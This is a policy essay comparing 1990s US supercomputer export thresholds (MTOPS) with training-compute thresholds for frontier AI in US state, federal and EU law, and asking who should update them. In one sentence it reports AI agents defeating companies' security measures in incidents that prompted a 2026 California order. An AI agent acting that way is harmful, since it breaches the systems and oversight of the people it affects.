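The departments that controlled American computer exports in the 1990s employed engineers, could consult national laboratories, and could change their definition of a supercomputer without a new law. They changed it seven times in about ten years. The government wanted manufacturers to sell powerful computers freely to allies but to apply for a licence before selling them to countries such as China and Russia, because a computer that forecasts the weather can also help design a submarine or simulate a nuclear blast. Congress had given the President broad power over these exports. The Commerce Department issued the licences, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State reviewed applications and advised on policy.

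### What MTOPS measured

From 1991, Commerce rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated the rating for each chip and machine, so they could tell before a sale whether they needed a licence, much as an AI developer can estimate training compute in advance.

The MTOPS rating was a poor guide to how fast a computer did real work. According to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), it depended almost entirely on clock rate, the number of cycles a chip completes each second. It did not account for how quickly the machine fetched data from memory or moved it between chips. At a meeting sponsored by the Defense Department in December 1997, officials, manufacturers and academics found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They still thought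 MTOPS adequate for a single processor, but advised the government to re-examine any such measure every two years. By 2000, experts in government and industry agreed that the rating was no longer valid.

Meanwhile, ordinary computers kept reaching ratings once found only in supercomputers. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated 408 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). A year later, single processors from Motorola and AMD rated 2,469 and 2,130, both above the 2,000 limit beyond which military buyers in China needed a licence. Manufacturers also sold servers with four or eight chips, and buyers could get still more computing power by clustering, or linking many cheap computers to work on one problem. By May 1999 engineers had built clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts,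 yet in August 2000 the government set its limit for China and Russia at 28,000.

GAO concluded from this that controlling individual machines could not work. Its own figures make that less clear for 2000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Taken literally, that makes a 70,000-MTOPS cluster equal to a purpose-built machine of about 23,000 MTOPS, slightly under the limit. Clusters were also harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Livermore expected this to trouble China and India less than the United States, since they had plentiful, cheap skilled labour.

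### Seven increases in ten years

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the export limit from 1992 in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in tier 1, mostly allies, needed no licence, and buyers in tier 4, such as Iran and North Korea, could get almost nothing. Most of the argument concerned tier 3, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. Until August 2000, tier 3 had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. The table shows the general limit for 1992 and 1994, and the civilian limit for tier 3 after that.

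| Date | Changed by | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Commerce Department | 195 | |
| 1994 | Clinton administration | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | Clinton administration | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | Clinton administration | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | Clinton administration | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | Clinton administration | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
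| January 2001 | Clinton administration | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | Bush administration | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold. On average, the government raised it every 16 months or so, by a factor of 2.7 each time. But it left the limit unchanged for three and a half years after January 1996 and then raised it five times in thirty months.

On the whole, the export limit kept up with commercial chips. A desktop computer's rating rose from about 400 MTOPS in 1998 to between 6,000 and 12,000 in 2004, or by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 a year. The limit rose by a factor of 1.7 a year from January 1996 to January 2002. That is a little over 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, between the slow and fast cases in the earlier drift example. The comparison is rough because it treats one chip as typical of 1998.

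Faster chips explain only part of the later increases. Officials set the 12,300 limit of July 1999 to match a server with eight Intel chips, each rated at 1,750. They set the 190,000 limit to match a server with 32 Intel Itanium chips, each rated at about 6,500. The limit rose about fifteenfold, while the chips became only 3.7 times faster. The remaining factor of four came from the decision to treat a 32-chip server, rather than an eight-chip one, as an ordinary commercial product.

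### The notice and the waiting period

Congress tightened controls on computer exports after exporters illegally sent 17 American computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Sun Microsystems machine reached a Chinese military research institute. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty over the shipments to Russia. The National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, enacted in November 1997, required exporters to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then had ten days to respond, and if any of them objected in writing, the exporter needed a licence.

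Like the CHIPS Act's definition of "legacy" chips, the 2,000 figure was a default that the executive could amend. To raise it, the President first had to send Congress a report on how far other countries could supply such computers, every military use buyers could make of them, and what those uses meant for American security. The new figure took effect 180 days later. This wait did not apply to the licence limit for civilian buyers, which the President raised with immediate effect in July 1999 and August 2000.

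At the growth rates above, desktop chips became 25 to 33 percent faster in the six months before a new notice level took effect. A level of 12,500 came into force on 14 August 2000, and sixteen days later the President announced that 28,000 would replace it. The new level came into force on 26 February 2001, by which time the President had already raised the licence limit to 85,000.

Congress shortened the waiting period for changes to the export limits in October 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a cut from 120 days to 60, although 120 days was the wait for moving a country out of tier 3, and they give six months for changing the performance threshold. The cut appears to have applied to the threshold, because the increase announced in January 2002 took effect on 5 March, 62 days later, while a change in Latvia's tier announced the same day had to wait 180 days.

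The law also made Commerce check the location of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that it allowed to be exported to tier 3 countries. Commerce had completed 104 of the 390 checks due on exports from fiscal year 1998, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700 checks. A Commerce official testified that some were for computers no longer advanced enough to need controls, so the outdated threshold was taking up enforcement staff's time as well as inconveniencing exporters.

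The law's most lasting effect was on the metric. Because Congress had written its requirements in MTOPS, Commerce believed that only a new statute could replace the unit. Partly for this reason, the United States refused in December 2001 to support a European proposal to drop MTOPS from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinate their export controls. President Clinton had recommended repeal in January 2001, citing the lack of a meaningful standard. The House voted 217 to 207 against repeal in May 2003.

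### The evidence for each number

The 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that Commerce and Defense had commissioned. The study concluded that computers up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available and impossible to control by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence behind this conclusion. The study also did not assess what countries of concern could do with such machines, although that was part of its assignment. Its principal author said the government did not collect the necessary data.

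Officials could not explain why they set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 when, according to the study, everything below 4,000 or 5,000 was already uncontrollable. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how other countries could use these computers to design nuclear weapons, but the officials who made the decision did not use it. The number of licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

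The 1997 law specified what the President had to report, but the first report, in July 1999, left out the effect on national security and discussed the economic importance of the computer industry instead, according to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999). The President's report called the newly decontrolled computers "widely available" and, by implication, uncontrollable, but neither it nor any regulation defined those terms. GAO asked Commerce to define them, and Commerce replied that they required judgment. Defense claimed that manufacturers would produce four-chip and eight-chip servers in the millions, but the industry forecast it had used put 2000 sales at about 550,000 four-chip servers and under 200,000 eight-chip servers.

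The August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. The full list was in a study that Defense and Commerce had paid for. The Defense agency responsible for that part of the report told GAO that it lacked the resources for an independent review.

Industry supplied much of the evidence. The 2000 limits followed manufacturers' forecasts of the chips they would sell over the next six months. The increase to 190,000 began with an August 2001 letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of computer companies and trade associations. Industry representatives told Defense officials that 32-chip Itanium servers would flood the market in early 2002, and the President's report named ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), whose staff contacted all ten, found that only Unisys was producing such a server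 by May 2002.

Unisys was the only company on the list with such a server, and its director of government affairs was co-chairman of the coalition. GAO reports both facts without connecting them, and they do not prove that the coalition shaped its request around one member's product. But the new limit did let Unisys sell the server to China without a licence.

Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply. Its officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for a formal study. Commerce disputed GAO's account, saying that it had consulted other agencies, foreign governments and an advisory committee, and that most Wassenaar members wanted to remove the controls altogether. Commerce did not always side with industry. It rejected an argument from makers of semiconductor equipment that foreign rivals were already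 selling to controlled countries, even though they brought proof. The computer decision therefore looks more like dependence on companies for facts than a general willingness to please them.

### What failed

The level of the threshold was the smallest problem. The government raised it in bursts, but about as fast as chips improved, and the 190,000 MTOPS limit was more premature than absurd. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses the episode to warn drafters of AI compute thresholds about definitions that agencies update too slowly, and adds that the metric also became obsolete. The metric seems to have been the bigger problem, since the Stanford study had already judged MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995 and the government used it for another ten years.

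The limit was meant to separate computers that mattered to foreign militaries from computers that anyone could buy, but by 2000 there may have been no number that did so. McLoughlin and Fergusson list military uses starting with aircraft design at about 4,000 MTOPS, and place nuclear blast simulation between about 10,500 and 21,000. The speeds of commercial servers were rising through that range. Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS limit was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that level met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

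The State Department conceded that the 2002 analysis had gaps but said that its main conclusion was still right, because buyers could do most weapons work on uncontrolled machines, only a little more slowly. Within the Defense Department, the science office thought that clusters had made the controls useless, while the intelligence agency thought that foreign users still had serious trouble building clusters. Both had technical staff, so a shortage of expertise does not explain the disagreement.

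More capacity would have helped in some places. GAO discovered the error about the 32-chip servers by asking ten companies what they were making, and Commerce could have done the same with very few people. Better intelligence on foreign weapons programmes would have needed a larger effort. The Stanford researchers had asked the national security agencies for it and received few answers. Using the laboratory findings in 1996 was a matter of procedure rather than capacity, since the government already had them.

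An automatic adjustment would have reduced the need for staff and forecasts. Sandia National Laboratory suggested that Commerce identify the chips that had entered mass production every six months and set the limit at a multiple of their performance. Another proposal tied the limit to a published ranking of the world's 500 most powerful computers. One official objected that a limit based on sales would ignore national security, but the existing limit already followed the market. Neither proposal solved the problem of clustering, and critics of the sales-based limit doubted that its data would be reliable.

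Replacing the metric, MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), took longest, although the agencies had enough engineers to work on it. In 2002 the State Department said that agencies and industry had been looking for an alternative for more than 15 years. It rejected one candidate, adjusted gigaflops (billions of FLOPS), as no better than MTOPS and unacceptable to the Wassenaar countries. In December 2005 those countries adopted a similar measure, adjusted peak performance. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe it as a weighted count of additions and multiplications on 64-bit or longer numbers. The United States adopted it in 2006. Critics had already objected that a new measure of speed would only replace one kind of relative speed with another. The new measure also didn't prevent buyers from linking together machines that each fell under the limit.

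## Training-compute thresholds in California, New York and Congress

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 again made the Commerce Department responsible for a computing threshold. The order required companies to report to the government on their most powerful AI models and largest computing clusters. It directed Commerce to define which models and clusters these were, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to keep the definition up to date. Until Commerce issued a definition, the order itself covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

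Commerce never replaced these figures, so the White House's interim definition was the only one ever in force. Commerce's export-control bureau proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. The order had lasted fifteen months, which is not long for writing a federal rule.

Legislators continued to use the threshold of 10^26 operations. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) calls California's frontier act, SB 53, the first American legislation with a minimum threshold of computing power. New York adopted the same figure, and a bill in Congress uses it too. The texts below all start with this threshold but differ on who may change the definition.

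| Law or bill | Further test | Who could change the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | None | Commerce Department |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Training cost above $100 million | A new state board with the Government Operations Agency, by regulation |
| California SB 53, summer 2025 draft | Revenue above $100 million | Attorney General, by regulation |
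| California SB 53, as enacted | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as California | Legislature, advised by a new office |
| Federal FRONTIER bill | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers | Congress, though a new Under Secretary could raise the thresholds |

### How well 10^26 picks out the models

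When the White House chose 10^26 operations, no known model had been trained with that much compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest known model at the time, used about 2 × 10^25 operations. So nobody could test whether models above the threshold were more dangerous than those below it. Epoch estimates that the first model to cross it was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

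These are estimates because companies seldom publish their training compute. Outsiders estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run. To check a model against the threshold, they have to rely on the company or on this rough calculation.

The number of models above the 10^26 threshold should grow quickly. Epoch projected in 2025 that more than 200 would exceed it by 2030, and JD Supra (2025), a site where law firms publish notes, gives a projection of about 30 by 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, cites a forecast that by 2026 some models would use about 100 times as much compute as models in 2023. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the likely result as scope creep, in which a law written for a few rich companies comes to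 cover many more developers. California's revenue test reduces this effect, since developers with less than $500 million in revenue have only light duties.

A fixed threshold also misses more models as algorithms improve, and estimates of the pace differ. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, which matches a 2020 OpenAI finding about image recognition. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs for a given performance halves about every eight months. Over the 38 months from October 2023 to December 2026, the slower rate would reduce the compute needed to match a 10^26-operation model to about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the faster rate to about 4 × 10^24, both well below the legal threshold.

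Distillation also weakens the threshold. A developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and the smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on a state report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, list distillation among the developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete. California's definition counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, but does not mention the compute used to train the larger model.

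The bill's compute threshold can exclude models that people ordinarily call frontier models. The committee's analysis of the bill lists R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of a modern frontier model. But Epoch estimates that R1 was trained with around 4 × 10^24 operations, about 1/25 of the bill's threshold for a frontier model.

R1 is also a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers build such models with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The statutory thresholds include this compute, but reinforcement learning can produce a better model with less compute in total. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5 earlier in 2025. Reasoning models also get better results by computing for longer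 each time someone uses them, and training thresholds don't include that compute.

### Which way the number should move

Whether these trends justify a higher or a lower threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover models that can do a given amount of harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, should fall as methods improve, by about 0.2 or 0.45 orders of magnitude a year according to the two efficiency estimates. A threshold meant to cover the leading developers should rise with the largest training runs, by nearly 0.7 orders of magnitude a year under the forecast in the committee's analysis.

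After three years the two answers would differ by a factor of roughly a thousand. Even the slower fall is about as fast as the drift in supercomputer limits, and the other rates are much closer to the fast case in the earlier drift example.

California's legislators had both purposes in mind. The statute calls for a definition that covers foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising the threshold over time. The committee analysis warned that the compute needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm may decrease, which suggests lowering it. An agency with power to reset the threshold would have had to choose between these aims, a choice that is as much political as technical.

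### California takes the power away

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's administration, and the board and agency would together have issued regulations updating which models the law covered. The bill would also have imposed much heavier duties than later laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) records criticism of its liability rules, its requirement that developers build in a way to shut models down, and its requirement that cloud companies check their customers.

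Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how and where people would use a system, and asked for rules that keep pace with the technology. That last point supported the bill's updating power, which the veto blocked along with the rest of the bill.

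Newsom then convened a working group of researchers, which published its findings in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group advised against relying on one metric for every purpose. It also wanted the state to have a way to update the numbers and "to change the metrics altogether". The history of MTOPS supports allowing for a change of metric.

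Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first followed this advice in part. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft would have used the 10^26 figure until the start of 2027. From then on, the Attorney General would have defined "large developer" by regulation and reviewed the definition every year. If the Attorney General adopted no definition, the 10^26 figure would have stayed in force. Because the delegation was express, it would have been on firm legal ground.

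The draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition upwards to keep pace with the leading companies, but not extend it to smaller developers or those well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that such a developer posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. The draft therefore left open the problem the veto message had raised, that cheaper models could also have dangerous abilities.

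Legislators removed the power in amendments dated 5 September 2025, six days before the committee's last hearing on the bill. The committee's analysis lists the change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate, supported it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weaker bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

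This is better evidence of industry influence than most of the rulemaking studies offer, because the legislature's own staff tied the changes to opposition. It still falls short of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The analysis does not identify who objected to the Attorney General's power or why. A reasonable person could object to it because the office consists mainly of lawyers and investigators, and the draft gave it no engineers. An engineer who distrusted the office's judgement would have asked for the same amendment as an industry that wanted a stable rule.

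### What the Department of Technology does instead

The final act gave the job of reviewing the definitions to the California Department of Technology, whose main duty in state law is to approve and oversee the state's IT projects. The act sets five criteria for the department's advice. Three are the usability questions mentioned earlier: advance notice for developers, simplicity and outside verification. The other two are input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. The department must also align its advice with any federal definition as far as that fits the act's purposes.

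The usability criteria all favour something like a compute threshold, whereas a test of what a model can do gives developers no advance notice. Only the general instruction that the definition reflect technological developments and the scientific literature addresses whether it covers the right models. The committee said the department may recommend definitions based on capability, but the five criteria weigh against this.

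To gather outside input, the department held information sessions and put a form on its website with a field for each of the three terms under review. It promised to read only responses that arrived before 1 June 2026. It told people not to include confidential or proprietary information and said it might publish every response with the sender's name. These rules make it harder to lobby quietly through the form, but they also prevent companies from using it to report how much compute their models actually took, which is the most useful fact they could offer. The department therefore has to rely on public estimates like Epoch's.

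California's register of reports to the legislature, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and another every January until 2039. It shows no filing yet.

The department advises on the definition, but a different agency collects the evidence that the act generates. Developers send reports of serious incidents, and summaries of risks from models they use internally, to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. The Attorney General brings enforcement cases. Steinbacher and Steinebach's finding about policymakers who hear from the people carrying out a policy suggests that this division of work makes a bad threshold harder to spot.

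Most of the recent advice to California's government on AI risk came through other channels. In September 2026, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, after AI agents defeated companies' security measures in incidents described in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report in November with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four of the experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House technology official, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report concludes that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow.

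That would reverse the approach of SB 53, under which companies write and publish their own safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the act, defends the original approach, arguing that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. To write the standards itself, the state would need that expertise too. According to the study's notes on contributors, one of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, an outside adviser has joined OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's 2025 working group, is now at Anthropic. The state and the companies are clearly hiring from the same small pool of people, though none of this shows that anyone's advice was biased.

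On 7 December 2026, three and a half weeks before the Department of Technology's report was due, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to revise SB 53. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a supporter's detailed reading of the bill, AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would also place outside evaluators inside the companies. The Attorney General, who in 2025 lost the power to update the definition, is a co-sponsor.

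### New York's office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment copied California's definitions almost word for word and dropped a useful clause from the 2025 bill, which had also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

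Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York thus rewrote the law's central definitions in 80 days, far faster than the federal agencies in GAO's sample made their rules. That speed depended on a deal the governor and lawmakers had already struck, so it is weak evidence of how long a contested change would take.

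The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the office's rulemaking power as broad and contrasts it with California, where no agency has anything similar. The text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is more specific about what that power is for. The office may:

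- adopt rules to implement the act "as needed";
- consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information after an incident or copies of companies' safety frameworks;
- accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's.

No provision lets the office change the 10^26 figure or the $500 million revenue test. The act has the office include "recommended updates to this article" in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. The natural reading is that only the legislature can change the numbers. The office could still affect who is covered in borderline cases, for example with a rule on how to count operations or on which later changes to a model are "material modifications". A company that disliked such a rule could argue that a general power to implement a law does not include a power to redefine its terms.

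Hochul announced the new office's first full-time hire in September 2026, only a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November the office had a name, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and had opened registration for large developers (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The Attorney General has set up a separate unit to enforce the law in court. The state does have related experience, since its Department of Financial Services has regulated cybersecurity at financial companies for almost a decade.

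The act sets no budget for the office and has the department divide the cost of running it among the large developers. This funding protects the office if the legislature loses interest, and it could pay for engineers. But a handful of companies will pay the whole cost, and each will have a reason to dispute the office's size. They cannot refuse to pay, because the act bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share.

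The office could use that disclosure statement to collect technical information. The act specifies only names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it also lets the office require other information. If the office asked each company for its training compute, it would have figures that California's Department of Technology lacks.

### Illinois and the federal bill

Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the California and New York acts as legislation built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the three state laws into federal law and then bar states from adding their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls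 this "reverse federalism" in the post *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER bill also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. Its heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending. A large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over the past 36 months. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion.

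A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private organisations that verify companies' safety work. The Under Secretary would have 180 days for each of three sets of rules, covering minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, licensing of the verifiers, and when a change to a model or framework counts as substantial or material.

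The deadlines look unrealistic. The rules in GAO's sample took four years on average, and CISA missed its deadline for the cyber incident rule even though the agency already existed when Congress assigned it the task. The Under Secretary would have to hire a staff while writing three rules at once, one of them for a verification industry that has barely begun. Under this pressure, the office would probably borrow heavily from the companies' existing practices. Congress invites this to some extent, because the frameworks should incorporate widely accepted industry approaches, according to the summary.

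The third rule affects which models the bill covers, because the bill counts compute from the original training run and from any "substantial modification". An official who decides what is substantial therefore also decides whether some models cross 10^26 operations. Under a narrow rule, a company could carry out many modest rounds of further training and none of them would count.

### Regulating companies instead of models

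The tiers in the FRONTIER bill resemble a proposal to drop the model threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to companies that do large-scale AI research and development, with spending as one possible test. They reason that many risks come from what a company does as a whole, including how it secures its models and uses them internally, and that a definition tied to one model's training will become outdated. Ball later joined OpenAI.

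A spending threshold has practical advantages. Companies already keep audited accounts, and a finance department can tell months ahead whether the company will cross the threshold. A company that adopts a more efficient training method stays covered by the law if it spends the savings on more research. The test also avoids the questions about distillation and reinforcement learning that make compute hard to count, so an agency with few engineers could apply it.

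The main weakness of a spending threshold is the one Newsom saw in SB 1047. A small company, or a large one with a small AI budget, could distil a dangerous model from someone else's without coming near the threshold. Revenue thresholds leave another gap, because a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would escape the heavier duties in California and New York however large its models were. The FRONTIER bill has the same gap despite its spending test, since a company must also have more than $50 million in revenue to count as large.

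SB 27, a second California bill from December 2026, would limit the share of computing power that the leading laboratories may spend on having AI improve itself. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it covers the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. Because the bill defines its targets by rank, it always covers five companies and the definition cannot drift. But a laboratory cannot be sure whether it is covered without knowing its rivals' progress. Measuring which laboratories are moving fastest is also a harder technical judgement than adding up operations.

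California and New York already combine compute and revenue thresholds, since a model must pass 10^26 operations before the company's revenue matters. Combining them lets legislators set the compute threshold lower without burdening small developers much. But a company below the compute threshold remains outside the law even if it has billions in revenue and a dangerous model.

### Fixed numbers or a power to update

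The usual argument for delegation, that an agency can act faster than a legislature, is weak in these two states. New York changed its definitions in under three months. California had a bill to change its threshold 14 months after Newsom signed the first one, though it may or may not pass. If the Attorney General had kept the rulemaking power, the first regulation would have been due at about the same time, on 1 January 2027. Companies can also plan around a fixed number, and it is harder to attack in court than a regulation.

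Letting an agency advise but not decide is a reasonable compromise for a state whose legislature moves quickly. A weak agency's mistakes do little harm when legislators can ignore them. The compromise fails if legislators ignore the agency's good advice too. AB 1's tenfold cut in the threshold came before the Department of Technology had reported, which is an early sign that this could happen. Better data would make the advice harder to ignore. California could give the department access to the Office of Emergency Services' reports and let companies submit compute figures in confidence.

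How much the definition matters also depends on what the law requires. The American Enterprise Institute's study defends transparency rules as the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If a law mostly requires publication, a company covered by mistake loses little, and a rough threshold is good enough. Wrongly covering or exempting a company would do much more harm under AB 1's embedded evaluators and SB 27's caps.

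Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. It can leave a technical term unchanged for decades, as it did with the small-motor definition, so a federal threshold needs someone who can update it. The FRONTIER bill would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. It would not let the Under Secretary replace training compute with another measure, and a similar restriction kept MTOPS in use after its critics had won the argument.

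Allowing the agency only to raise the threshold makes sense if the threshold is meant to track the leading companies, and it protects small developers from an overreaching agency. But a threshold meant to track dangerous abilities would need to fall, because developers can reach those abilities with less compute each year. The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent verification and incident reporting. A state that wanted to apply rules like AB 1's to models below 10^26 would first have to persuade Congress to act.

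## The EU AI Office and the 10^25 threshold

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the compute threshold, add other measures to it, and bring in individual models below it. The FRONTIER bill would not give an Under Secretary this freedom. The AI Office, a new department inside the Commission, does the technical work. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and its duties for developers of AI models began a year later, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, the Commission alone enforces the rules on models, while national authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act.

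### A test in words and a presumption in numbers

The EU AI Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. A company that puts one on the EU market generally has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model also has "systemic risk", the company must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers.

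A model meets the test for systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission expects this standard to rise as the best models improve, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

A company cannot apply such a test to a model it has not trained yet. Article 51(2) therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training at that level cost tens of millions of euros. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the compute thresholds for departing from technology-neutral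 law. The Commission is supposed to specify tools for judging capabilities directly. Until it does, a company's duty to notify the Commission depends almost entirely on the compute figure.

A company has to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate passes 10^25, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks and report the figure to two significant digits, along with the method it used. Under the guidelines, it may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A company with an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 could therefore exceed the threshold without knowing it.

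When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof and would normally rely on benchmark results or forecasts of them. Safety measures do not help its case, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has the risks that the safeguards address. The company's duties apply while the Commission decides. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the company a draft decision and hear its reply. It must give written reasons whether it accepts or rejects them.

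The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks, including its autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks;
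- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

Designation lets the EU cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch estimates was trained with less compute than either the European or the Californian threshold. California's law has no equivalent provision. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

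### How the Commission can change the number

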